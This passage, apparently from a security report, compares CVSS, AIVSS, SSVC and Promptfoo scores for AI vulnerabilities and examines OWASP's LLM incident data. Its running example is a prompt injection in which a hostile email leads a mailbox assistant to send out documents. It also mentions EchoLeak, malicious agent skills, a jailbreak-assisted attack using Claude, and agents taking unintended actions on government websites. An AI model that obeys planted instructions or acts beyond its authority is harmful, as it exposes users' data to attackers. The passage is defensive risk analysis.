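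An agent's powers can also count twice. OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach when they judge the CVSS impacts on subsequent systems. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development tools raises those impacts to High, and the same connection also contributes to the scores for tools, identity and multi-agent interaction. This double counting adds little to the example's score because the base score is already near 10, but it would add more for a flaw with a moderate base score.

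CVSS 4.0 and AIVSS can treat an unreliable attack in opposite ways. The mailbox assistant's variation from one run to the next could count as an attack requirement in CVSS 4.0, which lowers the base score, while in AIVSS it counts as non-determinism, which raises the factor sum. Neither the attack requirement nor the non-determinism factor uses the attack's success rate.

### Who can keep the scores up to date

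Westcott, who works for the security company Spektion, thinks most organisations can't use AIVSS effectively yet. Assessors need detailed knowledge of the system, expertise in agents and AI security, and a threat model of their own. He expects only the developers of an AI product to have all of this, but many of the factors depend on how the customer has set the product up.

He also doubts that anyone could keep the scores current. OWASP asks for a new assessment whenever a change might alter the system's risk. By Westcott's count, OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, had 555 stable releases between January and mid-July 2026. If only 3% of them made a relevant difference, a customer would have to rescore a single flaw more than 15 times in that time.

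Spektion sells software that monitors programs as they run, so it benefits if buyers lose faith in scores. The 3% is also an assumption for the sake of argument. But the general problem is real, and it is worst for products that update themselves. The mailbox company is better placed because it built its own assistant, knows its permissions and decides when they change. It could require a new score before approving any new tool.

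AIVSS needs only a CVSS 4.0 score to start from, and testers can work that out themselves. None of OWASP's ten examples relies on a published CVE. Westcott therefore seems mistaken in objecting that AIVSS needs one, which would exclude nearly every finding in a company's own software.

### SSVC: a decision instead of a score

OWASP wants organisations to use AIVSS alongside Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that leads to a decision through a series of questions. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University developed SSVC, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA later adapted it into its own decision tree. *SSVC.pm* (2026), which introduces a software package for the method, cites a common complaint about CVSS as the motive: a single severity number gives very little guidance on what to do next, so some organisations try to patch everything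 and others patch nothing.

To use a decision tree, a team answers a few multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether anyone is exploiting it and how much control it gives an attacker. Each combination of answers leads to an action. The mailbox company's tree might include questions about whether an outsider can trigger the flaw, whether a working attack exists and whether the assistant can reach confidential documents. If all three answers were yes, the company could switch off the sending tool today. If only the answer about confidential documents changed to no, the fix could wait for the next release.

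The questions differ between organisations because the same flaw can matter more to one than to another. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* gives the example of a supplier whose product includes a vulnerable library but doesn't use the faulty part. The supplier can wait, while the library's maker probably wants a patch as soon as possible.

SSVC avoids dubious arithmetic and requires a company to decide in advance which facts would justify an urgent repair. It still depends on judgement. Two assessors who disagree about whether the archive is confidential will follow different branches, though they will know exactly what they disagree about. A tree also includes only the factors its designers chose, so the mailbox company would need to add a question if it wanted the attack's success rate to affect the decision.

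OWASP's draft plan would use SSVC's decision tree to turn AIVSS severity bands into decisions about repairs. This will work poorly if most findings are rated Critical, because the severity band would do little to distinguish them. It would be better to base the tree's branches on individual factors, such as whether the agent acts without approval.

An online tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, already combines parts of the two methods without adding or multiplying any scores. The stated reason is that the distance from 2 to 5 on the CVSS scale isn't the same as the distance from 4 to 7. For each AI system, the user records whether each of ten agentic risk factors is present, absent, uncertain or not yet evaluated, and links known vulnerabilities to the factors they affect. The tool drops any vulnerability-factor pair in which the factor is absent or the CVSS severity is "None". It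 sorts the rest by the factor's status, from present to not yet evaluated, and uses CVSS severity only to order pairs with the same status.

Because the tool sorts by status first, a Low vulnerability linked to a confirmed factor comes before a Critical one linked to a factor that nobody has looked at. The tool labels the Critical pair as needing evaluation, so a careful user will notice it, but one who works down the numbered list could spend weeks on minor repairs first. Reading the list by CVSS severity as well would avoid this.

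### A commercial score that adds points

Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* describes the score in a commercial product for testing LLM applications. It uses the same 0 to 10 scale and severity bands as CVSS, but simply adds up four parts:

| Part | Points | How the product calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 1 to 4 | By type of vulnerability |
| Exploitability | 0 to 4 | 0 if no attack succeeds; otherwise 1.5 + 2.5 × success rate |
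| Human factor | 0 to 1.5 | A base of 0 to 1.5 for how easily a person could do it, × (0.8 + 0.2 × success rate) |
| Low complexity | 0 to 0.5 | For easy manual attacks, 0.1 + 0.4 × success rate |

Unlike AIVSS, this score uses the results of repeated trials directly. The mailbox leak succeeded in 15% of trials. If the testers classify it as data exfiltration and consider the attack easy, it gets 4 points for impact, 1.875 for exploitability, 1.245 for the human factor and 0.16 for low complexity. The total is 7.3, which is High. Uncertainty about the true success rate has little effect on the score, which would be 7.0 at a rate of 7% and 7.7 at 29%.

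The classification matters more. Promptfoo lists data exfiltration as Critical, with 4 points for impact, and prompt injection as High, with 3. The mailbox attack is both. If it is classified as prompt injection, it scores 6.3 and becomes Medium. One of Promptfoo's examples is data exfiltration through prompt injection, and it gets 3 points. This is the old disagreement about whether to rate an attack by its route or its consequence, and here a choice in a drop-down menu could settle it without anyone noticing. Paying customers can change the severity of each type, which helps if they do it before the test rather than after seeing the score.

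Promptfoo's formula bases impact on the type of vulnerability, so it has no input for what an agent can do. Two assistants that leak data at the same rate get the same score, even if one can reach only product brochures and the other can reach the payroll. AIVSS does account for an agent's tools and autonomy. A company could reasonably want that information as well as the attack's success rate, which Promptfoo measures. It can include the success rate and a list of the agent's permissions in the finding, whichever score it uses.

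Neither method was built mainly for jailbreaks that produce dangerous content. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a separate CVSS-style rating for those jailbreaks, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The rating is based on the capability an attacker gains, the scope and the ease of deployment.

Severity labels need checking even when software produces them. In a worked example from Promptfoo, biased hiring recommendations score 5.65. Promptfoo labels this High, though its own bands class scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium. It suggests repairing High findings within two weeks and Medium ones within 30 to 90 days.

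Promptfoo also calculates a score for the whole system. It takes the highest individual score and adds 0.5 for each further Critical finding and 0.25 for each further High one. Under this rule, a tester who reported the mailbox leak as three High findings instead of one would raise the system's score by half a point. If the company blocks any release that scores above a fixed limit, the extra half point could stop the assistant from going live.

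## How far assessors agree on severity

Every scoring method leaves some choices to the assessor, so a client needs to know whether another competent assessor would have made the same ones. People who use the same method can disagree, and one person can rate the same threat differently under two methods. Language models, which some companies are considering as assessors, can differ from people and from other models. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary software flaws, and very little concerns prompt injection.

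### People who use the same method

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant used version 3.1 to score four issues from short written descriptions. The researchers concentrated on attack vector, user interaction and scope, because experienced assessors had told them that these metrics cause arguments. They didn't examine agreement on the impact metrics, which depend more on details that a short description can't include.

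Participants agreed least about scope. For each of the five flaws examined for scope, about 60% chose "unchanged" and about 40% chose "changed", so two assessors picked at random would agree about 52% of the time. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to "10 coin tosses". The split was nearly the same for all five flaws even though the correct answer was not, so many participants were probably guessing or following a fixed habit.

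The result for user interaction is directly relevant to prompt injection. One of the flaws was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves hostile code on a web page and the code runs in the browser of anyone who visits. Of the participants who scored it, 58% said the attack required user interaction. FIRST's published examples also score it that way, because the victim has to navigate to the page. The mailbox attack also depends on a routine action, so FIRST's example strengthens the case for scoring it as "required" under version 3.1. Even so, the survey suggests that many assessors would choose "none".

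Suppose that assessors of the mailbox finding split in these proportions on both metrics, that the two choices were independent, and that everyone used NVD's values for EchoLeak on the other six. The scores would then be:

| User interaction | Scope | Share of assessors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Unchanged | 35% | 6.5 (Medium) |
| None | Unchanged | 25% | 7.5 (High) |
| Required | Changed | 23% | 7.4 (High) |
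| None | Changed | 17% | 8.6 (High) |

About a third of the assessors would rate the finding Medium and the rest High, before any argument about attack complexity or the document's sensitivity.

People also disagree with their own earlier scores. Nine months after the survey, 59 participants scored two of the same issues again, mixed with two that were new to them. At least one severity rating changed for 68% of them. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) were different, with 27 higher and 24 lower. Half the repeated issues were minor weaknesses, such as a missing protective setting, and some participants doubted that CVSS should cover these. But leaving out these weaknesses hardly alters the proportion of ratings that changed.

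Wunder and colleagues found no link between years of using CVSS and correct answers, though people who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read them. One participant admitted choosing a physical attack vector only to bring the score down to Low. When an assessor chooses a vector to justify a rating, the vector no longer describes the flaw.

Scores given at work may be more consistent than these, because assessors usually know more about a flaw than a short description contains, and colleagues often review the scores.

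### NVD's comparisons with Microsoft

NVD compares its own scores with those of vendors and briefly explains the differences. Its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) covers 40 flaws, each scored on eight metrics. NVD and Microsoft gave the same value for 263 of the 320 metrics (82.2%). They agreed on all eight metrics for only eight of the flaws, and a difference on a single metric can change the score.

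Microsoft and NVD agreed on the attack vector every time. They disagreed most about scope. Microsoft marked it as changed for 13 flaws, and NVD agreed on only one. EchoLeak was among the other 12. NVD's explanation, which isn't in EchoLeak's own entry, is that nobody had identified a security boundary being crossed.

The survey participants' repeated ratings changed in both directions, whereas NVD almost always changed the scope rating in the same direction. A consistent difference is less of a problem for customers, because those who know the pattern can predict how NVD will treat a vendor's claim of changed scope, and can ask the vendor which boundary it means.

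Later comparisons show slightly less agreement. The match was 76.9% in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/07/2026* (2026) and 78.1% in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (2026). Each covers only 40 flaws, so the figures don't establish a decline. Customers may be able to make fewer such comparisons in future because NIST is reducing its own scoring. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), some entries may be labelled "Not Scheduled" and lack consistent scores from NIST, so the vendor's score may be the only one.

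### The missing study of AI findings

No equivalent of the 196-person survey seems to exist for AI findings. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, note that no benchmark records how far independent assessors disagree about a single report. Their study uses reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software, where the vendor and the researcher agree on a CVSS score. For four of these reports, Feng and colleagues also looked up NVD's score. The two scores matched for one report. For the other three, Huntr's score was 9.3 against NVD's 8.8, 9.4 against 9.8, and 8.1 against 3.5.

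The four flaws were conventional ones in AI software, such as a missing password check when someone changes an account's email address. Evidence on prompt injection itself is limited to a few public cases, such as the two Copilot flaws that Microsoft and NVD scored differently. Those disputes concern scope, integrity and probably user interaction. Two of these metrics badly divided the survey participants, so assessors probably disagree about prompt injection at least as much as they do about ordinary flaws, but nobody has measured this.

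### One threat under different methods

Methods can disagree because they measure different things. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with SSVC, Microsoft's Exploitability Index and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. It measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.00 between CVSS and EPSS, and 0.01 between CVSS and the Exploitability Index.

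These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is. A severity score and a forecast of exploitation shouldn't be expected to match, and the study divided scores for both pairs into ten narrow bins, which counts near misses as disagreements. The disagreement is still serious in practice, because a company could change most of its repair list by changing its scoring method. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) summarises a comparison of the same four systems on 600 vulnerabilities from Microsoft's monthly updates, in which EPSS flagged very few and the other three put too many in their high-priority categories.

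In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) rated 52 threats to LLM-based systems with both CVSS 3.1 and the OWASP Risk Rating, which predates AIVSS. In the OWASP method, the assessor rates eight factors for likelihood and four for technical impact from 0 to 9, then averages each group. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to below 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. A table combines the two levels into a severity label; for example, high likelihood and medium impact give High.

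The OWASP and CVSS severity labels matched for 29 of the 52 threats. The OWASP label was higher for 17 and lower for six. Six threats were Critical under OWASP, including remote code execution and one agent infecting another, but none were Critical under CVSS.

The theft of users' data, for example, is Low under CVSS but High under the OWASP method, partly because only OWASP includes accountability, which is whether investigators could trace the attack to a person. The CVSS score is 3.1 because Moia and colleagues judged the attack complex, thought it needed a user's involvement and expected only a limited loss of confidentiality. In the OWASP method, the threat has a likelihood of 6.5 and an average impact of 3.75, based on ratings of 6 for confidentiality, 0 for integrity, 0 for availability and 9 for accountability. Without accountability, the average impact would be 2 and the label would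 be Medium.

One team made both sets of judgements, so differences between assessors do not affect the comparison, but it depends entirely on that team's view of each threat. Moia and colleagues describe the scores as their own interpretation, and they rated imagined attacks rather than flaws that testers found in a working system.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, compared CVSS 4.0 with a new score for agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that add abilities to an agent. A language model read each skill and chose its CVSS values, and ordinary software calculated the score. The model also rated five other dimensions from 0 to 3:

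| Dimension | Average for prompt-injection skills |
|---|---|
| How easily text can redirect the skill | 2.00 |
| Sensitivity of the data | 1.32 |
| Difficulty of undoing its actions | 1.79 |
| How far harm can spread | 1.32 |
| Added danger when combined with other skills | 2.00 |

These skills averaged 3.57 on CVSS, which is Low. The formula that Hossain and colleagues use to combine the five dimensions gives 5.7, which is Medium. They argue that CVSS misses the danger because it has no metric for how easily instructions can hijack an agent.

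That may be true, but the new score's first dimension hardly separates one kind of attack from another, since all seven categories of malicious skill averaged between 2.00 and 2.19. The low CVSS average is a poor guide to the severity of the mailbox finding, because a malicious skill is something an attacker wrote, whereas CVSS rates weaknesses in products that people would otherwise want to use. EchoLeak was a flaw in such a product, and Microsoft and NVD both scored it 7.5 or higher.

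CVSS can also give the higher score. A skill for controlling Windows computers scored 10.0 on CVSS and 8.0 on the new scale. The model recorded that attackers were already exploiting the flaw, although it had read only the skill's files, which couldn't show whether this was true. The mistake didn't affect the CVSS score, because CVSS 4.0 scores that metric as active exploitation when an assessor leaves it blank.

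### Language models as assessors

The choice of model had a large effect in that project. When Hossain and colleagues gave the same labelled set of skills to four models, Qwen2.5-32B flagged 95% as vulnerable and Mixtral-8x7B flagged 35%. The average risk score was 5.06 with Qwen and 1.74 with Mixtral. All four are old, fairly small models that anyone can download, so results may vary less among current models.

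Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, ran a much larger test on ordinary software. They gave six models the public descriptions of more than 31,000 flaws and compared the models' CVSS 3.1 values with the published ones. GPT-5 did best, matching 79% of the values on average. The other models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. Newer models have since replaced all six, including GPT-5 (released in August 2025).

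An average of 79% is less impressive for some metrics than for others, because a program that always gave the most common value would also be right quite often:

| Metric | GPT-5 | Always the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Attack vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
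| Privileges required | 72% | 50% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

GPT-5 was least accurate on availability and privileges required. It was 85% accurate on attack complexity, but answering "low" every time would have been almost as accurate. This is a particular weakness for prompt injection, where a low success rate often makes attack complexity the most disputed metric.

Jafarikhah and colleagues removed each flaw's CVE number because models given the number could recall the published score instead of working one out. A company testing a model as an assessor should therefore use findings that have never been public.

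Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 full bug reports from Huntr instead of short descriptions. In the best result, a model gave 49.58% of the reports the correct severity level. Answering "Medium" every time would have been correct for 39.17%. Most of the errors were overestimates, and at least 45% of the scores were too high with every model and prompt. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. A company that relied on these models would have treated too many bugs as urgent.

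The newest of the eight models was DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and the others included GPT-3.5-turbo and several very small models. Feng and colleagues also tried two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, but on four reports, which is too few to show how accurate newer models are. Opus, which could use a calculator program, made no arithmetic mistakes. Some of the older models had chosen a set of values and then miscalculated the score, which a company can prevent by having ordinary software apply the formula.

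### How wording moves a score

The way a report describes a flaw can change its severity score, even when the technical facts are the same. In one Huntr case, an attacker could overwrite files, and the report added that someone might use this to plant login keys. The agreed score included no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself disclosed nothing. Every model that gave a usable rating rated the confidentiality loss as high, treating something the attacker might do next as part of the flaw.

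Severe damage can also affect how assessors judge scope. In an example from FIRST's specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The specification rates scope as "unchanged" because Word and the files are under the same security authority. All eight models rated it "changed", and GPT-4o's explanation was that the damage extended beyond the application into the operating system.

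The report about changing an email address shows how much wording alone can change a score. Opus scored the original 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could go on to reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. Feng and colleagues had a model rewrite the report under fixed headings that separated the observed effect from the reporter's claims, and Opus scored that version 4.2. An earlier rewrite, which stated that the reporter claimed no takeover, scored 2.4.

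Bug bounty researchers have a reason to describe the worst possible outcome, because more severe flaws usually earn larger rewards. Paid testers may feel similar pressure to justify their fee. In the mailbox case, "an attacker could obtain the company's merger plans" and "the assistant sent one marked test document" could describe the same 6 successes in 40 trials. Assessors would tend to rate the loss of confidentiality as high from the first description and low from the second. The right rating depends on what else the assistant could have sent, which neither description establishes.

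Scoring only what the testers demonstrated can also produce the wrong score. Given the rewritten report on the file-overwriting flaw, Haiku based its score of 4.0 only on the harmless file the researcher had created. Feng and colleagues suggest scoring the capability an attacker gains, which is close to David C's advice to judge impact as if the attacker controlled the assistant's tools. For the mailbox, this would mean scoring access to everything the assistant can search and send.

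Missing information is harder to handle. Feng and colleagues count it as an error when a model assumes the worst about something a report leaves out, but NVD's analysts sometimes do the same. In the July 2025 comparison, they raised Microsoft's availability rating to high for eight flaws because the description listed "no limiting factors". But when EchoLeak's description didn't mention integrity, they assumed there was no loss. They may have treated the cases differently because the types of flaw differed, but a vendor can evidently change NVD's score by adding one sentence to a description.

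### When assessors agree on the wrong answer

A company might try to cancel out individual models' errors by asking several models and taking the most common answer. This works only if the models make different mistakes. In the study by Jafarikhah and colleagues, all six models gave the wrong value for availability on 28.7% of the flaws, and the wrong value for attack complexity on 17.9%. Programs trained to combine the six models' answers were right 79.5% of the time, only one percentage point better than GPT-5 alone. Even when all six models agree, they may all be wrong because the flaw's description is vague.

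Assessors can also agree on a wrong answer. In FIRST's published examples, cross-site scripting changes the scope, but most participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues chose "unchanged". A team that decided by vote would probably have recorded the wrong value.

Two methods can also agree because their ratings rest on the same assumption. Moia and colleagues gave seven jailbreak prompting techniques a High rating under both CVSS and the OWASP method. Both ratings depend on the team's view that a successful jailbreak gives the attacker complete control of the model. Microsoft and Google would treat many of the same attacks as content problems and give them no security severity rating.

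The published scores are an uncertain standard too. GPT-5 matched them 79% of the time, about as often as NVD's scores match Microsoft's. This suggests that some of the model's "errors" were answers a competent person could defend. It doesn't show that GPT-5 is as good as an NVD analyst, because the two figures come from different flaws and GPT-5 saw only a short description. To identify the real mistakes, Feng and colleagues propose having independent assessors score each report and explain their choices, then comparing the models' scores with the full set of defensible answers.

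Such a test would show whether assessors apply the definitions correctly, but not whether the flaws they rate highest are the ones attackers use. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* describes an analysis of roughly 132,000 CVSS scores that found no clear correlation between severity and likelihood of exploitation. So even if every assessor agrees on a high score, a company can't use it to infer how likely an attack is.

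## How often prompt injection causes real harm

A company with time to fix only one of two findings needs to know which is likely to cost it more. Suppose a leak from its mailbox assistant would cost £500,000 and has a 1% chance of happening in the next year. Its chatbot also sometimes quotes the wrong refund terms, which has a 50% chance of causing a £20,000 loss over the same period. The expected loss is £5,000 for the leak and £10,000 for the chatbot, so on these invented figures the company should fix the chatbot, even though a severity score would rank the leak higher. If the chance of a leak were 10%, its expected loss would be £50,000 and the company should fix the leak instead.

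The testers' 40 trials measured only one part of that chance, namely how often the assistant follows the instructions in a hostile email it has read. Across the confidence interval for that rate, the chance of at least one leak over 20 summaries ranges from 77% to 99.9%, which changes the annual risk by less than a third. The chance that anybody sends such an email could be one in a thousand or close to 100%, and evidence about it has to come from outside the test.

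### OWASP's 2026 ranking

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications used to be based entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the August 2026 edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. Using classifiers it built, the project identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort into categories. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

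OWASP's project leaders gave the vote more weight because they see the list as a product of consensus and didn't want one noisy year of data to override that consensus. The incident data's quarter weight is still enough to move an entry when the vote and the incidents differ widely. The weights are a policy choice and don't measure either source's reliability.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the document, gives the new order and the changes from the previous edition:

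| 2026 place | Risk | 2025 place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

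Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in the practitioner vote and the incident data, and excessive agency largely did too. The rankings differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but would have fallen outside the top ten if OWASP had used only the incident data.

Prompt injection could still account for hundreds of cases. At least ten categories had as many incidents or more, so if each incident was counted in only one category, prompt injection made up at most one eleventh of the total, or 603. OWASP couldn't classify 1,075 records, which is more than that maximum. There is no reason to think they were all injections, but if a sizeable share were, injection could have ranked higher.

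The final order is also hard to reproduce from the weights. If OWASP had averaged each risk's two ranks, with 75% of the weight on the vote and 25% on the incidents, prompt injection would score at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, because it ranked first in the vote and no higher than eleventh in the incidents. Sensitive information disclosure would score 2 if it came second in both, and would take first place. So OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, perhaps scores that reflected how far ahead prompt injection was in the vote.

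Many of the people who shape the list work for companies that sell protection against the risks it covers. Constantin (2026) notes in The Next Web that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. His co-lead, Rock Lambros, works for the security vendor Zenity, according to OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*. OWASP (2026) also welcomed four industry sponsors, including F5 and WitnessAI, when it announced the new edition. These interests are a reason to treat the vote with caution. But the project also published incident data that weakened the case for its own first entry, and it could easily have left those data out.

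### Whether defenders' effort explains the low count

OWASP explains the gap by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Invicti reports that the document calls this a "defense effect". Some of the effect is probably real, because nobody reports a breach to a vulnerability database if defenses have reduced it to a routine event. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database, the breach becomes "a log entry".

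OWASP's account has several problems as a full explanation, though. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet the vote and the incidents agree about those. OWASP would need to explain why defensive effort lowers the incident count for one risk but not the other. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with successful defence keeping the count low. Invicti, which accepts OWASP's explanation, describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a "mostly undefended" route, so defensive effort can't explain a shortage of recorded attacks there.

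A vulnerability database includes flaws that only researchers have exploited, so the number of entries doesn't show how often prompt injection causes real harm. Laboratory attacks on agents still succeed often enough to give researchers plenty to report. A company's monitoring might stop a criminal from exploiting a flaw that a researcher can still find in a copy of the product.

No count of harmful incidents could lower prompt injection's ranking if a high count is taken to show that it is dangerous and a low count to show that defenders are holding it off. Testing whether defenses explain a low count requires a separate measure of companies' defensive effort, such as the number of attempts they block.

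### Missing reports and misleading labels

Companies may not report attacks. A business that loses a document through its AI assistant gains little by publishing the details, and may never discover the cause. In the ServiceNow case, an investigator who saw only the user accounts might have blamed a careless or dishonest administrator.

Vendors of hosted services can also fix a flaw without their customers doing anything, whereas public vulnerability records developed largely to tell people what to patch. Microsoft published a CVE for EchoLeak anyway, but the three vendors of the coding agents that Aonan Guan attacked issued none. A count based on public databases would include EchoLeak but could miss the flaws in the three coding agents.

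European law now requires some of this reporting. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Constantin reports maximum penalties of €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. If the authorities publish totals by cause, these notifications could eventually show whether vendors know of injection attacks that the public doesn't. But the law governs products rather than how a company deploys an agent, so a company that built its own mailbox assistant would probably not have to report attacks on it.

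Even a complete set of reports could undercount prompt injection if people file them by consequence. The mailbox leak was a disclosure of sensitive information caused by prompt injection. A classifier that had to choose one label could reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure, especially when the public description is a single sentence about leaked data. An injection that makes an agent delete files could likewise end up under excessive agency.

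A diagram in OWASP's own document shows how the categories overlap. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to the list, describes the diagram as three rings, with the ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle, and the final impacts at the centre. The amplifiers include excessive agency and hidden context exposure. One attack can therefore pass through three of the ten categories, and counting it in only one makes the other two look rarer. Eric sensibly concludes that an injection's severity depends on how many of the amplifiers are present.

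Misinformation may be more likely than prompt injection to be counted. Anyone who receives a false answer can find the error by checking it, and can report it without knowing how the system works. Identifying an injection usually requires someone to find the planted text and trace its effect through the logs. Some of the difference between the two counts could therefore reflect how easy each problem is to recognise.

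### Attackers with easier routes

A criminal who wants a company's documents can already send phishing emails, buy stolen passwords or exploit outdated software, and these methods work even against companies that don't use AI. A prompt injection has to suit the victim's assistant, and the attacker often can't see why it failed. If the older methods still work, few attackers have a reason to learn prompt injection, however susceptible assistants are to it.

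This would explain why researchers find the weakness so easily but the records contain few attacks. It also implies that the count could rise quickly as assistants gain access to systems such as payroll, which makes them more worth attacking. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first made the list, and that agents with memory, tools and file permissions had become the norm by 2026.

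The explanations can all be partly true. They predict different things, however, and have different consequences for the mailbox company:

| Explanation | Data that would support it | What it would mean for the mailbox company |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' effort | Many blocked attempts in company logs, and more successful attacks where similar systems have weaker defences | A poorly defended assistant is at greater risk than the public count suggests |
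| Under-reporting | Far more cases in the confidential files of insurers and incident responders than in public databases | The risk is higher for everyone |
| Fixes without notice | Many more injection flaws in vendors' repair records than in their public advisories | Public databases are a poor guide to a supplier's history |
| Labels based on consequences | A much higher injection count after two people relabel a sample by both cause and consequence | Some of the harm is already in the figures under another name |
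| Easier routes | Few hostile messages sent to decoy assistants, and breaches where attackers ignored an exposed agent | The risk is low for now but could change |

The easiest test would be to relabel records OWASP already has. A random sample of a few hundred would be enough to show whether injection is rare or mostly filed under other categories. The sample should include some of the 1,075 records that the classifiers rejected, since those may be too vague to sort because nobody established the cause.

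Decoy assistants would take longer but would measure how often attackers try, which none of the existing records can. Researchers could set up mailboxes that look like those of ordinary companies, connect each to an assistant with a store of fake documents, and count the hostile emails that arrive. The count would show whether successful attacks are rare because few people attempt them or because most attempts fail.

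On current evidence, the way incidents are labelled and missing reports seem more likely to explain much of the gap than defensive effort alone. The Guan case shows that serious flaws can go without a public record, and OWASP's own diagram shows that its categories overlap. How much each factor contributes is still unknown.

### What testing firms can add

Penetration testers see flaws that never reach a public database, because their reports go to the client. Their figures measure how common a weakness is among the systems they test, not how often anyone attacks it, so a weakness in 90% of assistants could still lead to very few thefts.

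The samples are also small and far from random. Kroll's total of more than 100 assessments in 2025 covers clients who chose to pay for a test, and Kroll sells those tests. If a firm found injection in 60 of 100 assessments, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 69%, which is narrow enough to be useful. The bigger uncertainty would be whether those clients resembled other companies. They might be unusually careful, or they might have bought a test because they already suspected a problem.

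Microsoft's red team has a different interest, since it tests its own company's products and doesn't depend on outside clients. It has found that indirect injection is the most reliable way into an agent. This is good evidence that a determined attacker could succeed, but it only compares techniques and doesn't show what share of products is affected. The reports to Google's AI bounty don't give a rate of injection either, because they covered many kinds of problem and came from researchers who chose their own targets.

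Severity ratings are even harder to compare between firms. One firm may report every assistant that follows planted text and rate each one High, while another applies rules like Microsoft's and gives no severity level unless data leaves or an action follows. If both tested identical systems, the first would seem to have found more injection, and more serious injection. To make prevalence figures useful, firms would need to report how many of the tested systems read outside text, how many of those followed a planted instruction, how many let the instruction cause a loss, and which scoring method they used. The mailbox company could then compare its system with others that have similar connections, rather than with every chatbot a firm has examined.

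### Confirmed attacks in 2025 and 2026

Many of the best-known cases, including EchoLeak and the ServiceNow leak, are demonstrations by researchers. They show that the harm is possible, and they belong in a severity rating. Cases in which someone attacked an organisation without permission and investigators established how are more useful for estimating likelihood.

OWASP's round-up of such cases from 1 January to 11 April 2026 also documented eight major incidents, according to the website Claw Times, and mapped each to both the LLM list and the agentic list. In one incident, which began in late December 2025, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and related tools to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits against Mexican government agencies.

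That attack did not depend on the agencies having any AI. The attackers used the model themselves, so they didn't have to plant instructions for a victim's assistant to read. They may have had to jailbreak Claude to get round its refusals, but the agencies couldn't have prevented that by changing an assistant's permissions. A company that estimates its exposure from the number of "AI incidents" needs to exclude cases like this first.

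Even when thieves take over a victim's own AI tool, the cause may not be prompt injection. If a company loses £5 million and the only published detail is that thieves "hijacked" its payment assistant, readers can't tell whether injection was involved.

The thieves could have planted instructions in something the assistant read, but they could also have stolen an employee's login, taken the assistant's credentials or altered its software. Each would require a different fix, and thieves who already had a login might not have needed prompt injection. The theft should count as prompt injection only if the technical findings show planted instructions.

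In a raw count of several thousand incidents, that £5 million theft would add one case, the same as a chatbot's false answer. A company that cares about rare, very large losses also needs to know the size of each incident.

Agents can cause harm without an attacker. When Claude models took unintended actions on government websites, nobody had planted instructions telling them to. Such cases would support ranking excessive agency high even if prompt injection turned out to be rare.

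### Estimating the likelihood for one company

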